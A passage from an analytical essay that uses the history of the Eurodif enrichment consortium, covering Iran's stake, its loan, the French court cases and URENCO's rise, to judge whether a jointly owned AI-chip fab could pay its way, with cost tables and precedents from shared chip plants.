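These shares moved over time. Barzashka, in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, quotes an American study from 1977 that gives the earlier division. Iran described a later one in a note that the nuclear agency circulated to its members, the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). Counting the shares held through Sofidif, the figures are:

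| Country | Share in 1977 | Share in 1980 | Share in Iran's 2010 note | Yearly output at the 1980 share (million SWU, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 43% | 51.53% | 56.67% | 5.6 |
| Italy | 25% | 16.25% | 11.11% | 1.8 |
| Belgium | 11% | 11.11% | 11.11% | 1.2 |
| Spain | 11% | 11.11% | 11.11% | 1.2 |
| Iran | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.1 |

Tying output to capital removes price as a common source of quarrels between owners. If Eurodif charged 100 francs more for each SWU, Iran would pay an extra 108 million francs a year for its tenth of the output. Eurodif would earn an extra 1.08 billion francs, and Iran's tenth of that would also be 108 million. The price hardly mattered to any owner as long as they all bought in proportion to their shares and nobody taxed the profit.

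This balance depends on the owners wanting the output. A partner that has no use for its fuel still has to pay for it and then resell or store it. A high contract price makes the fuel harder to resell without a loss.

Iran held its 10% of Eurodif indirectly, through a minority stake in Sofidif. If Cogema decided how Sofidif voted, it controlled more than 61% of the votes in Eurodif in 1980, including the votes attached to Iran's 10%. Iran had bought a claim on fuel and dividends, but it had little say in how Eurodif ran the plant.

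### Italy cuts its share

Italy's original quarter of the output was enough for around 25 reactors of 900 megawatts. Italy never had more than four power reactors in operation. Its nuclear programme had fallen behind the plans on which it had based its investment, and it could not use the fuel, but the IAEA expert group noted that it still had to take and pay for its share. (The group put that share at 23%. Both Genton and the American study of 1977 put it at 25%.)

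After new negotiations, each of the two Italian bodies reduced its holding from 12.5% to 8.125%. Cogema took up the combined 8.75 percentage points, raising its direct stake from just under 28% to 36.53%. Together with France's part of Sofidif, this stake gave France its first outright majority of Eurodif's capital. By the time of the division in Iran's note, Italy had dropped another five points and France had gained the same amount.

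Italy could give up part of its commitment because France was willing to take it on. France was building reactors quickly and wanted an assured supply, so another 945,000 SWU a year was more useful to it than to any other partner. If all the partners had cut their programmes together, none would have wanted the surplus. The owners of a fab could face that problem in a slump, since demand for chips tends to fall in many countries at once.

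The IAEA group thought that these transfers had made Eurodif less multinational, and concluded that a joint plant needs a solid economic justification just as a national one does. But the transfers kept the plant financed. Eurodif's rules protected the company by making partners pay for their own bad forecasts, and whenever a partner could no longer pay, the host took a larger share of the plant.

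### Iran buys in

Iran joined more than a year after Eurodif was founded, in effect taking over the 10% that Sweden gave up when it left in March 1974. Arms Control Today and the IAEA group both count Iran among the founders, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, gives a more precise history in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989).

According to the court, the two governments signed a broad agreement on scientific and industrial cooperation in 1974. Two further agreements, on 23 February 1975, committed Iran to lending the CEA $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. A separate agreement created Sofidif and transferred enough Eurodif shares to it to give Iran control of 10% of the capital. It also entitled Iran to 10% of the enriched uranium. Many newspaper accounts date the loan to 1974, probably because of the first agreement.

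At the 1975 exchange rate, Iran's loan to France was worth about 4.3 billion francs, more than a quarter of the plant's eventual cost, although Iran owned only a tenth of Eurodif. Nobody disputed in court that the money had gone towards building the plant.

Lending to the CEA instead of to Eurodif protected Iran if the plant failed commercially, because the French state would still owe the money. The arrangement was riskier if Iran fell out with France, because the French state would be holding $1 billion of Iran's money and French courts would decide whether it had to repay it.

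The partnership grew closer in its first few years. In 1975 the Eurodif partners formed a second company, Coredif, to study future demand and build another diffusion plant if the market justified it. According to the American study that Barzashka quotes, Eurodif held 51% of Coredif, France 29% and Iran 20%. Including its tenth of Eurodif's 51%, Iran would have had about a quarter of the second plant, but the partners never built it. In 1977 Iran paid Eurodif a further $180 million in advance for enrichment services, according to Arms Control Today.

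### The default and the frozen loan

The Iranian revolution of early 1979 brought in a government that did not want the Shah's nuclear programme. Before formally withdrawing from its commitments, Iran had stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it would need and had suspended the advances it owed as a shareholder and the payments it owed as a customer. In June 1979 it told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its purchases. According to Genton, Iran made contradictory statements about whether it would keep its stake in Sofidif.

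No delivery to Iran was overdue yet. The plant had only begun production that year. Iran was due to send its first natural uranium to Tricastin in June 1980, and Eurodif was due to return the first enriched uranium in January 1981.

Eurodif and Sofidif responded by going to arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, asking for a ruling that Iran was in default and an assessment of the damages. They also asked the president of the Paris commercial court to freeze the money the CEA owed Iran, so there would be something to collect if they won. The court granted the freeze, known as a conservatory attachment, in October 1979.

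Eurodif put its loss at more than 9 billion francs for 1981 to 1990. Iran's tenth of full output over those ten years would have been 10.8 million SWU, so the claim comes to about 830 francs per SWU, or nearly $200 at the time. The IAEA group later gave a market price of $60–80 per SWU for the late 1980s. Eurodif therefore seems to have claimed the whole price Iran would have paid, with some allowance for inflation, and not just its loss after reselling Iran's share.

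The French state owed Iran the money through the CEA and had guaranteed the loan. Through Cogema, it was also the main owner of both companies that were asking the court to stop the repayment. Iran had in effect lent money to its business partner, and the freeze let that partner keep it while they argued about who had broken the contract.

### Whether a court could hold a state's money

Iran appealed, arguing that French courts could not seize its money. States generally have immunity from execution, which means a court may not seize their property, even to secure a claim against them. There is an exception for property that a state has committed to ordinary business. Over the next ten years, French judges had to decide whether the loan fell under that exception.

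The Paris Court of Appeal ruled for Iran in April 1982 and lifted the freeze. It accepted that the loan had financed a commercial plant, but reasoned that the dollars, once repaid, would be ordinary public funds because Iran could spend them on anything.

In March 1984 the Court of Cassation overturned that decision. It found that the frozen money came from the funds Iran had committed to the nuclear programme. If that programme was commercial, and if the French companies' claim arose from it, immunity would not protect the money. The court sent the case to the Court of Appeal of Versailles to decide whether the programme was commercial.

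The Versailles court found in July 1986 that the activity fell under private law and upheld the freeze. Iran appealed again and lost in March 1989. Its lawyers had pointed out that no clause in the loan contract tied the money to a commercial purpose. The Court of Cassation replied that judges could use any evidence of the purpose, including other agreements to which the two states were not strictly parties. It also held that a pending arbitration did not prevent a French court from freezing assets in the meantime.

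Under these rulings, the more closely a state's money is linked to a joint plant abroad, the weaker its immunity in a dispute. This helps the other partners, who need some way to make a sovereign state pay. Arbitrators cannot collect the damages they award, so a partner with no assets in the host country would be much harder to pursue.

Framatome, the French company that was to build reactors in Iran, pursued its own claim to the Court of Cassation in *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome* (1990). The central issues were again immunity and the money Iran had lent to France. The cancelled reactors complicated the eventual settlement, because Iran and France had to resolve much more than the enrichment contract.

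### Repayment and settlement

The two governments began negotiating before the courts had finished. In July 1986, the month of the Versailles ruling, they reached a tentative agreement under which France would repay an initial $330 million. Officials initialled a revised text in late October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986), France did not contest that it owed the loan, but claimed Iran owed it far more for the uranium and the reactors.

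The newspaper reported France's counterclaim as $14 billion, with $9 billion for enrichment and $5 billion for the reactors. These figures were almost certainly in francs, since Eurodif had claimed 9 billion francs in court. Fourteen billion francs was then worth a little over $2 billion.

By this time, pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were holding eight Frenchmen, and their demands included repayment of the loan. Both governments denied any connection. But French officials repeatedly said they hoped Iran would use its influence to free the hostages once the loan dispute was over, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. After the last captives came home in May 1988, unnamed sources told reporters that the loan settlement was part of the deal, according to Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached*. The French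 government denied paying a ransom.

France paid the first $330 million in November 1986, according to an announcement by Iran's official news agency reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). In May 1987, Iran's parliament approved an agreement to send the rest of the dispute to international arbitration, the energy industry newsletter MEES reported in *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). By September 1989, France had repaid $630 million and the two sides had agreed to hold monthly talks, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989).

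Arbitrators meanwhile ruled for each side in disputes over the reactors. In February 1991 they ordered Framatome to pay Iran 550 million francs for unfulfilled obligations and interest, according to MEES's *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn* (1991). By October another tribunal had ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other French companies 4.06 billion francs, or $716 million, for a cancelled power station, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991). The second award probably strengthened France's position in the final negotiations.

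The governments settled at the end of 1991. Arms Control Today reports that Iran got back a total of $1.6 billion, covering the loan and interest. French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurance company. Iran kept its stake in Sofidif.

If the reported instalments were the only payments, Iran earned roughly 3% a year on its loan. American consumer prices rose by about 6% a year over the same period, so the repayments bought much less than the original loan could have. France had received cheap finance for a plant that was by then running at industrial scale.

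### The fuel that Iran never received

By the time of the settlement, Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and wanted its enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. The refusal was also consistent with the Western sanctions already in place against Iran.

The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later said that the 1991 settlement agreements gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology. The two explanations are compatible, because the original purchase contract had run out and the settlement did not replace it. But the settlement also abandoned the principle on which the partners had built Eurodif, since Iran now owned a tenth of the company with no claim on its output.

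Iran presents this as proof that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers. In a 2010 note to the IAEA, it argued that it should have received some enrichment in return for its 10% stake in Eurodif and the $1 billion it had lent at a crucial moment. It had received none for either its research reactor in Tehran or its power station at Bushehr, and it concluded that it should enrich uranium at home.

The note omits that Iran itself cancelled the purchases in 1979, eighteen months before the first enriched uranium was due, and that France had repaid the loan with interest by the end of 1991. France can fairly say that Iran broke its contracts and asked for the benefits after the contracts had expired. Eurodif had reserved capacity for Iran and went without its payments for most of the 1980s.

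Iran's case is stronger for the period after 1991. It had settled the dispute and was still a shareholder, but was no closer to getting fuel. Even with a valid contract, it would have needed the French government's permission to export the uranium, and there is little reason to think France would have agreed. Nobody can be sure, because Iran gave up its purchase rights before they were tested.

Other cases in the same note support Iran's argument better. Iran wrote that it had paid an American company more than $2 million before the revolution, and that Washington then blocked both the reactor fuel and a refund. A court ordered the German company Siemens to deliver 110 tonnes of enriched uranium, but the German government would not allow the export, and Iran sold the material to URENCO in 2003. The French government also kept 50 tonnes of Iran's unenriched uranium gas, despite a ruling from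 Lausanne. These are Iran's own accounts, but they describe suppliers keeping goods that Iran had bought or was owed under a judgment, whereas Iran had withdrawn from the Eurodif purchase.

The grievance affected later attempts to keep enrichment out of Iran. Around 2006, Russia offered Iran a share in a joint enrichment company on Russian soil, an arrangement much like Eurodif. Arms Control Today suggested that Iran's memory of the French venture might explain its reluctance. The Hindu reported that at fuel talks in Vienna in 2009, Iran asked to exclude France from a proposed supply arrangement, citing France's past failure to deliver. Many Western governments suspected that Iran wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons, in which case no guarantee of foreign fuel would have been enough. Even so, Eurodif gave Iran a respectable argument for refusing such offers.

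A country considering a share in a foreign fab would have similar doubts. Its contract might promise it a tenth of the chips, but the host government could block them by refusing an export licence. It would help if the host promised to license the partners' agreed shares, particularly if the partners defined in advance what could suspend that promise. Otherwise, a partner could keep its stake without receiving any of the output, as Iran did with Eurodif.

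### What is left of Iran's stake

Iran's shares continued to earn dividends, but by 2007 it could no longer collect them. The UN Security Council had listed the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran in Resolution 1737, which froze its funds. A French decree of 8 February 2007 required the economy minister's permission for any payment to the organisation, and the foreign ministry said France was refusing permission for the Sofidif dividend. By then, Sofidif did little except sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass dividends to its own two shareholders.

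The Tricastin diffusion plant closed in 2012, but Sofidif still exists. Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* lists it as a French company with about €21 million of share capital at the end of that year. Orano, which took over Cogema's nuclear fuel business, holds 60%. Iran received a 40% stake in 1975 and appears to still hold it.

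## Why URENCO kept its market and Eurodif's plant became obsolete

URENCO's centrifuges outlasted Eurodif's diffusion plant, although Eurodif looked like the safer investment in 1980. Diffusion then accounted for 98% of the world's enriched uranium, and France had already mastered it. Eurodif's plant at Tricastin was on its way to 10.8 million SWU a year, while Genton expected URENCO to reach only 1.2 million by 1985. By 2022, URENCO could produce 17.9 million SWU a year, and Eurodif's plant had stood idle for a decade. Orano was enriching uranium next to it with centrifuges based on URENCO's technology.

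URENCO kept its market and Eurodif's plant became obsolete mainly because Eurodif's gaseous diffusion process used far more electricity than URENCO's centrifuges. Eurodif also had to commit to a very large plant before anyone knew how much fuel the world would need, whereas URENCO could add capacity as orders came in. Joint ownership had less to do with either outcome.

### What the electricity cost

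Diffusion takes about 1,400 stages to make reactor fuel, whereas a centrifuge plant may need only 10 to 20, each with many machines working side by side. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3099* (2004), a merger decision about the two companies, put electricity use at about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and 50 for modern centrifuges.

The IAEA group assumed a power price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price:

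Diffusion: 2,500 × $0.03 = $75 per SWU

Centrifuge: 50 × $0.03 = $1.50 per SWU

At 10.8 million SWU a year, the difference of $73.50 comes to about $794 million a year. (The IAEA group put the electricity cost of diffusion close to $60 per SWU, but its own figures for power use and price give about $79.)

At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a diffusion plant's electricity would have used up nearly all of the late-1980s market price of $60–80 per SWU. By 2005 the price had risen to $90–110. After paying for electricity, a diffusion plant would have had $15–35 left for everything else, while a centrifuge plant would have kept almost all of the price. Eurodif may not have been losing money, because power companies buy most of their enrichment under long-term contracts, at prices that can differ a good deal from the spot price. Centrifuge plants also cost more to build for the same output, but the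 IAEA group still expected them to earn a comfortable margin.

### One large plant or many small additions

Eurodif's engineers started up the Tricastin plant in sections. It had 2.6 million SWU of capacity by the end of 1979 and was approaching 6 million in October 1980, with the rest due by 1982. But the sections were parts of a single plant, which the French government had guaranteed to complete, and the partners could not stop halfway if demand turned out lower than expected.

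Demand turned out lower than forecast. Genton wrote that Western countries would have about 40 million SWU of annual capacity by 1985, which matched their forecast demand. In 2004, the whole world needed only about 38 million, according to the IAEA group.

The plant nevertheless had a long working life. Eurodif delivered about 9 million SWU in 2002, enough for 75 to 90 large reactors by the Commission's figures, and kept the plant running for another ten years. The partners had to pay for their shares of its output, so it had customers from the start, and France's own reactors needed a great deal of fuel.

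URENCO never had to make such a large commitment. Centrifuges are economic even in plants of less than 2 million SWU a year, so a company can build a large plant in stages, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. URENCO's three European plants had reached a combined 6 million SWU by 2005. It opened a fourth plant in New Mexico in 2010, and is now adding 700,000 SWU there in eight cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges. Each cascade adds about 87,500 SWU, somewhat less than one large reactor needs in a year. The sixth cascade had started production by October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026), and the last is due in spring 2027.

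Building in stages also lets a company install better machines as its engineers develop them. In 2004 the Commission described centrifuge rotors as one or two metres long. The World Nuclear Association now gives a height of three to five metres, and a longer rotor does more separating. (The two descriptions may not cover exactly the same manufacturers.)

Eurodif had no comparable way to improve. It ran a plant but never made enrichment equipment, and it depended on France's CEA for new technology. French researchers looked for a successor to diffusion, working on their own centrifuge, lasers, a chemical process that reached the pilot-plant stage, and a plasma process that they suspended around 1990. None of these led to a commercial plant.

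### France turns to URENCO's centrifuge

By the early 2000s, Areva, the forerunner of Orano, owned the Tricastin plant. Areva knew that diffusion cost too much and that the plant would not last indefinitely. The CEA had put its centrifuge and laser work aside, so Areva talked to centrifuge manufacturers and chose URENCO. Areva's chief executive, Anne Lauvergeon, called this "by far the most economic, the least risky and the quickest solution", in a trade journal that the Commission quotes.

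Areva bought half of ETC, URENCO's centrifuge business, in July 2006 (Areva 2006). According to the Commission, URENCO wanted a return on its investment in the technology, partly from the sale and partly from ETC's larger customer base. URENCO and Areva still had to compete in selling enrichment.

The IAEA group saw it as a weakness of Eurodif's model that foreign shareholders could take part in a broad decision to change technology but had no access to the detailed assessment of its risks. They had to trust France's confidential judgement on the largest investment decision since the original plant. URENCO's founders, by contrast, could consult their own centrifuge engineers.

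Areva planned to start the new plant, Georges Besse II, in 2007, but it began commercial operation only in April 2011. The diffusion plant stopped in June 2012, and its replacement reached its full capacity of 7.5 million SWU in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *EU funding for French enrichment plant expansion*.

The CEA had proposed opening the new plant to foreign partners on much the same terms as Eurodif, but they took only a small stake. The French energy company GDF Suez (now Engie), a group of Japanese investors and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power together bought 12% of the operating company, whereas foreign shareholders had held nearly half of Eurodif in 1980.

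### The glut of the 2010s

Enrichers were heading for a surplus before Georges Besse II opened. In 2005 the IAEA group counted annual capacity of 50 million SWU and demand of 38 million, and noted that all the commercial enrichers were about to rebuild their plants at the same time, with some expansion. The Fukushima accident in 2011 then reduced demand for reactor fuel.

The companies could not easily cut production, because centrifuges are expensive to stop and restart. Instead, they used some of the spare capacity to extract more uranium-235 from each tonne of natural uranium. This practice, called underfeeding, leaves the enricher with spare natural uranium that it can sell, and it added to a surplus in the uranium market. The spot price of a SWU fell from $160 in 2010 to $60 in March 2016.

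At $60 per SWU, a diffusion plant paying 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity would have lost $15 on each SWU before any other costs. URENCO's centrifuges used so little power that it could keep them running, and its long-term contracts gave it some protection from the spot price. Still, *Urenco 1970‒2020*, a 2020 history by Bannink for a group of anti-nuclear organisations, described large overcapacity, a shrinking order book and an uncertain future for URENCO.

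Building in small steps had helped URENCO avoid plants it did not need, but URENCO could not cheaply switch off the ones it had. Areva benefited from being able to cancel a plant before building it. It had planned a $2 billion plant in Idaho with 3.3 million SWU of capacity, and in 2009 it applied to double that capacity. The American regulator granted a licence in 2011, but Areva never built the plant, and its successor, Orano, gave up the licence in 2018.

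### Both companies expand again

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many European and American power companies wanted an alternative to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, which has the world's largest enrichment capacity. The United States had relied on Russia for up to a quarter of its enriched uranium and will ban all Russian supplies from 2028, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The spot price for enrichment rose from $92 in March 2022 to $200 at the end of 2025, and was also $200 in June 2026.

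| | URENCO | Orano (whole group) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | €2.10 billion | €5.14 billion |
| Net income, 2025 | €249 million | €404 million |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | €645 million | €2.70 billion |
| Net income, first half of 2026 | €13 million | €173 million |
| Order book | €27.3 billion (June 2026) | €34.2 billion (end of 2025) |
| Enrichment capacity, 2022 | 17.9 million SWU | 7.5 million SWU |

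The financial figures are not directly comparable, because Orano also mines uranium and recycles spent fuel. Its 2025 profit would have been a small loss without favourable changes in the money it sets aside for closing old plants, according to Orano's *2025 annual results* (2026). In the first half of 2026, extreme weather interrupted production in both its mining business and the division that includes enrichment, according to Orano's *2026 half-year results in line with annual outlook despite circumstantial production stoppages* (2026).

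URENCO had more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, according to its *Full year 2025 audited financial results* (2026). Its revenue fell 22% in the first half of 2026, mainly because more of the year's deliveries were due in the second half. Urenco's *Interim Financial Statements* (2026) put its order book at €27.3 billion, up from €21.3 billion six months earlier. A stronger dollar can explain at most about €0.6 billion of the increase. The orders extend into the 2040s and are worth about 13 years of revenue at the 2025 rate. Some come from electricity generators that expect to supply AI data centres.

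URENCO reported net cash of €637 million in June 2026, but this included €723 million reserved for its Dutch and American nuclear liabilities. Without those funds, it owed lenders slightly more than it held in cash and deposits. It also recognised €4.2 billion of future costs in its accounts, largely for dealing with depleted uranium and dismantling its plants. An enricher keeps these obligations long after it has sold the fuel, so net cash alone overstates URENCO's financial strength.

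#### New plants and public money

URENCO plans to add 4.6 million SWU in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany by 2036. The largest part is a new plant at the New Mexico site, with 2.1 million SWU in up to 24 cascades. Construction should begin in 2029, and the first cascades should start production in 2032. Urenco (2026) said that new long-term customer contracts supported the decision, and that it had invested more than $5 billion of private capital at the site since 2006. Power Magazine's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* also describes the new investment as privately funded. In Britain, however, the government is helping to pay for a plant at Capenhurst that will make fuel enriched up to 20% for new types of reactor.

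Orano is adding 2.5 million SWU to Georges Besse II at a cost of about €1.7 billion. It is building four more modules of the kind it already operates, and expects to start the first in 2028 and finish the extension in 2030. At the June 2026 spot price, the extension's full output would sell for about €440 million a year, so almost four years of sales would match the construction cost, before running costs. The European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, is lending €400 million, nearly a quarter of the total, which Orano planned to draw during 2026.

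Orano also wants to build a centrifuge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and has obtained $900 million from the US Department of Energy for new American capacity. It based its licence application on the one for the abandoned Idaho plant, but the regulator found few similarities that could speed up the review and extended it to June 2027. Orano still expects to start enriching at Oak Ridge in 2031, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026). In September 2026 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, already a minor shareholder at Tricastin, signed a letter of intent with Orano for long-term cooperation on enrichment, according to World Nuclear News' *Orano, KHNP expand cooperation in uranium enrichment* (2026).

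### How much credit joint ownership deserves

URENCO and Eurodif differed in both technology and governance, so comparing only those two cannot separate the effects. Enrichers that belonged to a single country help to fill the gap:

| Enricher | Ownership | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif | Several countries | Diffusion | Closed its plant in 2012 |
| American diffusion plants | One country | Diffusion | Became obsolete |
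| URENCO | Several countries | Centrifuge | 17.9 million SWU a year in 2022 |
| Rosatom | One country | Centrifuge | 27.1 million SWU a year in 2022 |
| USEC's American Centrifuge | One country | Centrifuge | Ended operation in 2016 without a full-scale plant |
| Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited | One country | Centrifuge | Less than 0.1 million SWU a year in 2022 |

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American diffusion plants became obsolete as centrifuges matured. Diffusion therefore failed under national ownership too, and different voting rules would not have saved Eurodif's plant. Rosatom built the world's largest enrichment business without a foreign co-owner.

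Other companies that chose the centrifuge had less success. USEC, an American company, tried to go straight to machines about 13 metres tall, each meant to do several times the work of a European one. The IAEA group called the project technically risky in 2005, and USEC largely halted it in 2009 for lack of finance. Japan's company has spent years replacing its older centrifuges and has repeatedly fallen behind schedule. URENCO, by contrast, had a reliable machine and enough customers to keep building it.

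Joint ownership probably helped sales, because it gave each country a larger market for its centrifuges than its own reactors could provide. It probably saved less on research than the founders had hoped, since they spent years developing separate machines. They had also invested heavily in centrifuges before they founded URENCO, which contributed to the company's later profits.

Protected home customers are a weaker explanation for URENCO's lead. France's large reactor programme kept Eurodif's plant busy but could not make diffusion cheap. European law also requires power companies to submit their enrichment contracts to the Euratom Supply Agency, which can give European enrichers some protection from imports, but this applied to both companies' customers.

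Government support matters more in the present boom because the American ban will remove a large competitor from URENCO's biggest growth market. Orano benefits from the same ban and has received more direct public finance for its expansion. URENCO's governments may also have helped by accident, because their plan to sell the company lapsed and it kept the same owners through the glut.

The IAEA group wanted any joint plant to have a solid economic justification. Because enrichment needs so much capital, the group said, a plant makes economic sense in the short term only if it serves a large fleet of reactors or can compete on the world market. Eurodif had such a fleet, mostly in France, while URENCO started with a much smaller home market and had to compete abroad.

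## Whether a jointly owned fab could pay its way

A jointly owned fab could probably cover its costs while AI chips remain scarce, but only if its owners kept it busy and its engineers got nearly as many working chips from each wafer as TSMC does. A fab costs almost as much to own idle as running. Several chip companies spread that cost through arrangements similar to Eurodif's offtake shares.

Chipmaking, however, changes far faster than enrichment. Eurodif ran one plant with one technology for 33 years. To stay at the leading edge, the owners of a fab would have to pay for a new process node every two or three years. They would also be competing with a company that spends more on new factories and equipment each year than most groups of states could easily raise.

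### What a leading-edge fab costs

In December 2023, the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a fab able to process about 50,000 wafers a month at 2 nanometres would cost roughly $28 billion, and a 3-nanometre fab of similar size about $20 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*). Most of the money goes on machines. By June 2026, TSMC had paid about five times as much for its machinery as for its buildings, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

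Depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads a machine's price over its expected years of use, made up 42% of TSMC's production costs in the first half of 2026. In the same six months, TSMC spent NT$847 billion (about $27 billion) on new plant and equipment, nearly 2.4 times its total depreciation.

That spending is still rising. TSMC invested $40.9 billion in 2025, according to AllMind's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from the company's October results call that TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 building projects under way. On average, analysts expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027, enough to pay for more than two and a half fabs of the kind the consultancy described.

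A newcomer also has to develop a process or license one. Rapidus, a Japanese company, was founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. Its plan for that node comes to more than ¥4 trillion (about $25 billion), according to *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, an outline from Japan's industry ministry (METI). About ¥2.6 trillion of that is for research and development, and only ¥1.6 trillion is for mass-production equipment. Rapidus expects to need another ¥3 trillion or more for the 1.4-nanometre generation, and wants to introduce a new node every two to three years.

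TSMC spent about $4.4 billion on research in the first half of 2026, but that was only 6% of its revenue. A group with a single fab would have to spread the cost over far fewer wafers.

### The cost of one wafer

A simple formula shows how much depends on keeping the plant full:

cost per wafer = F/(uQ) + v

F is the fixed cost per year, which the owners pay however many wafers the fab makes. Q is the number of wafers it could process in a year, and u is the fraction of that capacity in use. The variable cost v is the cost of what each extra wafer consumes, such as silicon, chemicals and some of the electricity.

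This estimate uses F = $6 billion a year, Q = 600,000 wafers a year and v = $4,000 per wafer. Q is the capacity of the $28 billion fab, which is 50,000 wafers a month. Writing off $28 billion evenly over five years gives $5.6 billion a year, and the other $0.4 billion is an allowance for staff and upkeep. The figure for v is a guess. For a rough comparison, TSMC spent about $1,800 per wafer on everything except depreciation in the first half of 2025, based on its accounts and the shipments in its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). That average includes many older, simpler chips, so $4,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer seems reasonable.

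| Capacity in use | Wafers a year | Cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600,000 | $14,000 |
| 80% | 480,000 | $16,500 |
| 60% | 360,000 | $20,700 |
| 40% | 240,000 | $29,000 |

TSMC reportedly charges about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, and supply chain sources expected a 1.4-nanometre wafer to cost up to $45,000, according to TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025). At $30,000 per wafer, the fab in the example would break even with less than 40% of its capacity in use.

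The example leaves out two large costs, so it makes the business look easier than it is. If the owners borrowed the whole $28 billion at 5%, interest would at first add about $2,300 to the cost of each wafer. If they also spent as much on research as Rapidus plans to, and recovered that money over five years of full production, each wafer would cost another $5,500. A newcomer's wafer would then cost nearly $22,000, even with the fab running at full capacity.

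Moreover, customers pay for chips that work. Suppose TSMC gets 27 good AI chips from a $30,000 wafer, or about $1,110 a chip, and the new fab gets only 12 because it has twice as many defects. To match TSMC's price per good chip, the new fab could charge no more than $13,300 for a wafer. That is less than the cost of making the wafer, even before interest and research. With all costs included, the fab would need about 20 good chips per wafer to break even.

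Even TSMC loses some of its margin when it starts a new node. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 as it shipped more 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC could easily absorb that drop, but a consortium would have no older fabs earning money while its engineers learned.

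### When an owner stops buying

Suppose five states each own a fifth of the fab and each take 120,000 wafers a year at cost. One of them cancels its AI programme and no longer wants its share.

| What happens to the fifth share | Cost per wafer for the other four owners | What the fifth owner pays each year |
|---|---|---|
| The owner takes it as agreed | $14,000 | $1.68 billion, and it receives the wafers |
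| The owner stops, with no take-or-pay contract | $16,500 | Nothing |
| The owner stops, but must cover its part of the fixed costs | $14,000 | $1.2 billion |
| As above, and the fab sells the wafers elsewhere for $12,000 each | $14,000 | $240 million |

Without take-or-pay, the other four owners would each have to pay an extra $300 million a year. If a second owner then left, costs for the remaining three would rise again, to about $20,700 a wafer, and a third might well leave too. Take-or-pay prevents this because the state that changed its plans still bears the cost.

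The contract should probably require a departing owner to cover fixed costs, not the full price of its wafers. If it paid the full $14,000 for each wafer the fab never made, the other owners would gain $480 million a year from its departure. The departing owner should also get credit for any wafers the fab resells. In a shortage, the fab could sell them for more than they cost, and the departing owner might owe nothing. The obligation matters most in a slump, when several owners may want to leave at once.

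A member's promise to pay is only worth something if the other members can collect the money, and Eurodif had to go to court when Iran stopped paying. The owners of a fab could ask each member to deposit its share of one or two years of the fab's fixed costs in advance. Large chip buyers already accept something similar. In June 2026, TSMC held about $7.3 billion that customers had paid to reserve capacity, up by almost a quarter in six months. TSMC and each customer later agree whether to refund the money or deduct it from the customer's bills.

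### How chip companies already share plants

The chip industry's closest equivalent to Eurodif is SSMC, a factory in Singapore. TSMC, the Dutch company Philips and an investment arm of the Singapore government agreed in 1999 to set it up. TSMC now owns about 39% of it, and NXP, the former chip division of Philips, owns the rest. The two must together buy at least 70% of the factory's capacity, but TSMC need not buy more than 28%, which is about 39% of that commitment. If either company defaults and use of the factory falls below a set level, the defaulter must compensate SSMC for all related unavoidable costs.

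SSMC's rule is less strict than Eurodif's. The owners commit to only 70% of the output, so the plant can sell the rest elsewhere, and an owner that defaults pays nothing if other customers keep the plant busy. TSMC reported no default as of June 2026. However, the Singaporean state did not remain an owner; TSMC and NXP bought its stake in 2006.

Kioxia of Japan and SanDisk of the United States share memory chip production in a similar way. Kioxia holds 50.1% and SanDisk 49.9% of their joint companies, which own machines inside Kioxia's fabs. Each partner normally takes half of the wafers at cost. SanDisk must pay half of the fixed costs even if it orders fewer wafers, but pays variable costs only on its own orders. This arrangement matches the third row of the table above. In January 2026 the partners extended their agreement for the fabs at Yokkaichi to the end of 2034.

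Intel and Micron tried the same thing in the United States with less lasting success. They formed a memory venture in 2006, with Micron holding 51% and Intel 49%, and divided the output roughly in proportion to their investments. Intel later needed less of the output and sold part of its interest in 2012. Micron bought the rest in 2019 and was left with a plant in Utah that it could not fill. It put the cost of the unused capacity at more than $400 million a year, and sold the plant to Texas Instruments in 2021. Like France after Italy cut back, Micron ended up with a larger share of the plant, but it had much less use for the output than France did.

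#### TSMC's plants in Kumamoto and Dresden

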